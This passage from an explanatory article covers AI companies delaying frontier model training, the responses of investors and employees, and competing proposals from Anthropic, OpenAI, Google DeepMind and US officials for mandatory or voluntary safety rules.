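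OpenAI's record on its 20% pledge supports Dickens's view. Anthropic's recent record is better. During its delay, it moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to alignment, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. Its rivals were close behind at the time, which is when Dickens expected companies to refuse. But much of the work was on security, including fixing more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and staff transfers are weak evidence of how many chips alignment will get once AIs do most of the research.

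Investors do not always push companies to go faster. Anthropic's shares, which were listed on 19 November after the company raised $81.3 billion, rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay. This is weak evidence, because a broker recommended the shares and they joined an MSCI index on the same day. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks a slowdown would help the laboratories financially, because each generation of models costs more than the last and investors would see a clearer route to profit. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman, who think the industry needs to slow down. Nvidia sells the chips, so fewer new models would mean fewer orders.

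Pressure to slow down also comes from inside the companies. Axios reported in late November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed the companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of that reporting, according to Ya Libnan. Employees are hard to replace, so they may have some influence over company decisions. But if the most worried ones resign, those who remain may be more willing to continue.

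### Rules for every company

A company that fears losing its place has good reason to want a rule that covers its rivals too. Competitors may not be able to write that rule themselves, because a court might treat an agreement to slow down together as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the August pauses to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement of this kind.

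Amodei therefore wants Congress to act. He proposed five principles, including independent audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block the training or release of a model, and the law would restrict fully automated self-improvement. Companies could not keep training or deploying models above a certain level of capability without the required safeguards, and regulators would set the exact thresholds.

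OpenAI supports mandatory rules too. In September, Lehane (2026) called for national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and promised support for state laws until Congress passed those requirements (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). But in November, Altman and Brockman did not explain how the government should enforce their limits, or what would happen to a company that broke them. In July, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test the industry's most capable models. On 30 November, he endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

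David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the large companies that help write them. He argued that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb the cost of audits, but the makers of many small custom models cannot. Amodei says his rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he has not said where that line is. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while this debate is public and most people are wary of the industry.

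The White House has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed an accord there agreeing to police themselves. The same day, Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement. Until that changes, a developer that falls behind on alignment would stop only voluntarily. Anthropic will face that choice in January, when it decides whether its next model is ready to train.
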